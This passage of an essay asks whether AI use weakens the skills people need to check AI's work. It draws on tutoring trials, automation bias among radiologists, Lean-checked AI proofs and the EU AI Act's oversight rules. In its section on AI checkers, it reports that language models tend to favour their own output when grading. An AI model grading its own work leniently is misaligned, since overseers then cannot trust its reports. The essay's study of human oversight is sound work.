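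In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (2014), Adams, McLaren and colleagues had some of 208 middle-school students correct and explain a fictional student's errors with decimals, while the rest practised by solving equivalent problems with feedback. Many students believe, for example, that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7.

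The two groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the group that had corrected errors was ahead by about 0.6 standard deviations. Those students were also better at judging whether their own test answers were right, which helps in deciding what to double-check, though they liked the lessons less. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* adds that the method seemed to work for students of varying ability.

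Other studies have been less encouraging. In 2011, the same research group gave erroneous examples to 255 students in grades 6 to 8, who learned no more than students given worked examples or partly supported problem solving. In 2020, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues added erroneous examples to a fraction tutor for undergraduates and found no benefit (*Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*).

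Students' prior knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl reported in 2007 that students with good prior knowledge of probability learned from examples containing errors, while those who knew little did better when the errors were highlighted. A beginner who can't find the mistake doesn't get much practice at explaining it. This suggests that people should learn to do a task before, or at least while, they learn to check it.

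None of these studies measured how well people check AI's work. Each erroneous example contained an error by design, so students didn't have to decide whether to look for one, as people overseeing AI must, often after a long run of correct output.

### Does AI help weaken the skills that checking needs?

The argument from tutor trials to oversight holds only if four claims are all true: the design of help affects which skills people can later use alone, everyday AI gives help in the form that teaches least, people need those same skills to check AI's work, and nothing else can do the checking for them.

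There is good evidence that the design of help matters, at least in the short run. In the Turkish trial, a chatbot that gave answers lowered test scores, while a version of the same model that gave hints didn't. The timing of corrections mattered in the experiments with LISP and spreadsheets. But the tests in all these studies came within about a week, so the differences may not last. Less help isn't always better. When Vanacore and colleagues delayed hints and feedback in ASSISTments, the average student did slightly worse.

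Everyday AI probably resembles the answer-giving chatbot in much of its use, but not all, depending on who is using it and why. Most people in one online experiment mainly asked the assistant for answers, but few of the Middlebury students had ChatGPT do the work for them. People at work usually want the finished product, and a coding agent delivers one without being asked to explain anything.

Mathan and Koedinger's learners had a tutor that told them when they had overlooked an error. People who delegate work to AI may get plenty of practice at reviewing it, but an error they overlook at work may come to light months later or not at all, and they can't learn from misses they never hear about.

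The claim that checking a task depends on skill at doing it has some direct support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of which were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
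| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

When the suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have thought its beginners were as good as its experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but even they were wrong more than half the time, so a hospital can't rely on expertise alone to guard against bad suggestions.

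Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closest to connecting how people learn with AI to how well they can check its work. The programmers who had an assistant fell furthest behind on debugging, which involves diagnosing faults, but they weren't tested on reviewing an AI system's code. The Turkish students who copied wrong answers also failed to notice errors, though they may not have been looking for any.

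A better experiment would randomly assign people to learn a skill with or without AI, then have both groups check AI work, some of it correct and some with planted errors. Without the correct work, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Even if AI does weaken these skills, not everyone needs to keep all of them, as long as enough people in each field can recognize bad work. But experts start as beginners, and the evidence of harm is strongest for beginners. A hospital could have excellent overseers for 20 years while failing to train their replacements.

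### Can proof software or other AI do the checking?

The best reason to doubt that human checking will matter much is that AI now outperforms most people in many fields. If a system is right far more often than its overseer, she may add more errors than she removes by overruling it. In mathematics, AI has moved faster than specialists can follow. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on November 25 that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, "already feels like last week's news".

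A proof from earlier that month shows how work can be checked without a person who could have done it. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, implies that on random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. PSI announced the result on November 6 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), with a complete version in the proof-checking language Lean.

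Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules, whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof. Because the program does the checking instead of a person, someone who could never have found the proof, and can't follow it, can still know that the theorem is true.

However, Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone has written in its language. If that statement differs from the conjecture, a valid proof will establish the wrong thing. To rule this out, a person who understands the subject has to read the formal definitions, which is far less work than finding or following the proof.

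InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Jim Halverson separately checked the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were preparing a shorter account. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

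He also had to correct misreadings of the result. It neither rules out quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones nor changes how to build them. A reader could be certain the theorem was true and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

People may not have time to study every such proof. In his post on the conjecture, Aaronson wrote that long-standing open problems were falling too fast for him to write about every major result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responded to an AI proof of a problem he had worked on and left open in 2016. He hadn't had a chance to study the proof but presumed it was correct, partly because he had heard there was a Lean version. That is sensible, and experts may increasingly work this way, relying on software to check correctness and saving their attention for what a result means.

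Most jobs don't produce anything that Lean could check. A sales report can bury its most important finding without containing a false sentence. No fixed rule determines which finding matters most, so someone who knows the business has to judge that.

Another AI system might also be able to judge an AI's work. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticize code, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. AI checkers have improved a lot since then, but language models tend to favor their own output when grading. If a company lets a model grade its own reports, poor reports could therefore get high marks.

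Software already checks formal proofs better than people do, and AI reviewers are useful for code. Checking open-ended work is harder to hand over. AI may come to judge such work better than people who know the job, but testing whether it has will require a standard of good work that doesn't come from the models, and for now that standard has to come from people.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes organizations responsible for the competence of people who work with AI. An amendment in July 2026 softened the general duty and postponed the stricter rules for high-risk systems.

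The general duty, in Article 4, has applied since February 2, 2025, to the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The current text, dated July 27, 2026, and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". They should consider what their staff already know and where the staff will use the system, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

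European Union lawmakers made the change because they concluded that a strict duty didn't suit every organization and burdened smaller ones in particular, according to the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people make an "informed deployment of AI systems" and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. An accountant could gain all of that from a short course on chatbots and still be unable to find an error in an AI system's tax calculation, because the duty is about understanding AI and oversight also requires understanding accounting.

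The rules for high-risk systems come closer to that. They cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
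- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

These abilities match the parts of oversight fairly well, though the list qualifies them with "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because noticing an error achieves little if the overseer can't act on it.

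| Duty | Who has to meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and users of AI systems | February 2, 2025; current wording from July 27, 2026 |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, for listed uses; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Organizations using high-risk systems | The same two dates |

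A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from these high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. As a medical device, AI for colonoscopy would usually come under the 2028 date. An ordinary coding assistant normally isn't high-risk, so only the literacy duty covers the people who use it.

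Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a test of competence, a minimum standard or a schedule for refresher training. For one kind of system, remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, the employer has to decide what competence is necessary. Testing people with the AI switched on could easily mislead the employer, since the inexperienced radiologists looked as good as the experts whenever the AI's suggestions were right.

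### Which measures could preserve skill?

Some of the best evidence supports regular tests without AI. These tests measure what people can do alone and also give them practice. In 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The rereaders recalled slightly more after five minutes, but a week later they recalled 42% of the passage, compared with 56% for the students who had written down what they remembered.

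Remembering a passage is much simpler than using a professional skill, but professional skills also fade without use. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found losses of more than one standard deviation after a year without practice, with greater losses for mental tasks than for physical ones. A single test at hiring therefore isn't enough. Nobody knows how often a doctor or programmer who uses AI every day would need to work without it to stay competent, and the right interval probably differs between skills.

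Some employers might instead keep AI away from beginners until they have learned the basics. The evidence for this is mixed. Waiting would probably have helped the programmers who were learning a new library. But in the cover letter experiment, people who practiced alone learned almost nothing, while those who had an AI tool improved. In the study by Fischer and colleagues, university students who had to read on their own first did worse than those who had an AI tutor throughout.

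An AI-free period makes most sense in work where beginners can see their mistakes in the result. It suits programming better than letter writing, because beginners can see when a program fails but may not notice when a letter is dull. The period should end when beginners pass a test of their skill, rather than on a fixed date.

Guarded defaults, which make an assistant give hints unless the user asks for more, are easy to add and prevented nearly all of the harm in the Turkish trial. Most of the experiments on steering learners that Contractor and Reyes reviewed support the same conclusion. But the people in these studies were trying to learn or had been told to. A lawyer with a deadline will switch the hints off, and a student can open another chatbot. A default is more likely to help where a teacher or supervisor also wants people to learn.

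Aviation has been trying longer than any other field to preserve a skill that automation makes unnecessary on most days. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors. It issued broader guidance in 2022. The advice is plausible, since pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely in a simulator, but nobody seems to have tested it in a trial. In 2016, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency lacked a good way to assess pilots' manual flying or their monitoring of the automation.

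The advice may also emphasize the wrong skill. In the 2014 simulator study, pilots had more trouble with reasoning than with handling the plane. Overseers should therefore practice working out what has gone wrong, as well as doing the routine task by hand.

Employers could give reviewers practice at catching errors by planting known errors in a small share of the AI's work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. This would make errors less rare and give reviewers feedback that ordinary work doesn't, much as Mathan and Koedinger's tutor did. The results with erroneous examples are a reason to try it first with people who already know the job. Employers would also have to remove every planted error before the work reached a customer.
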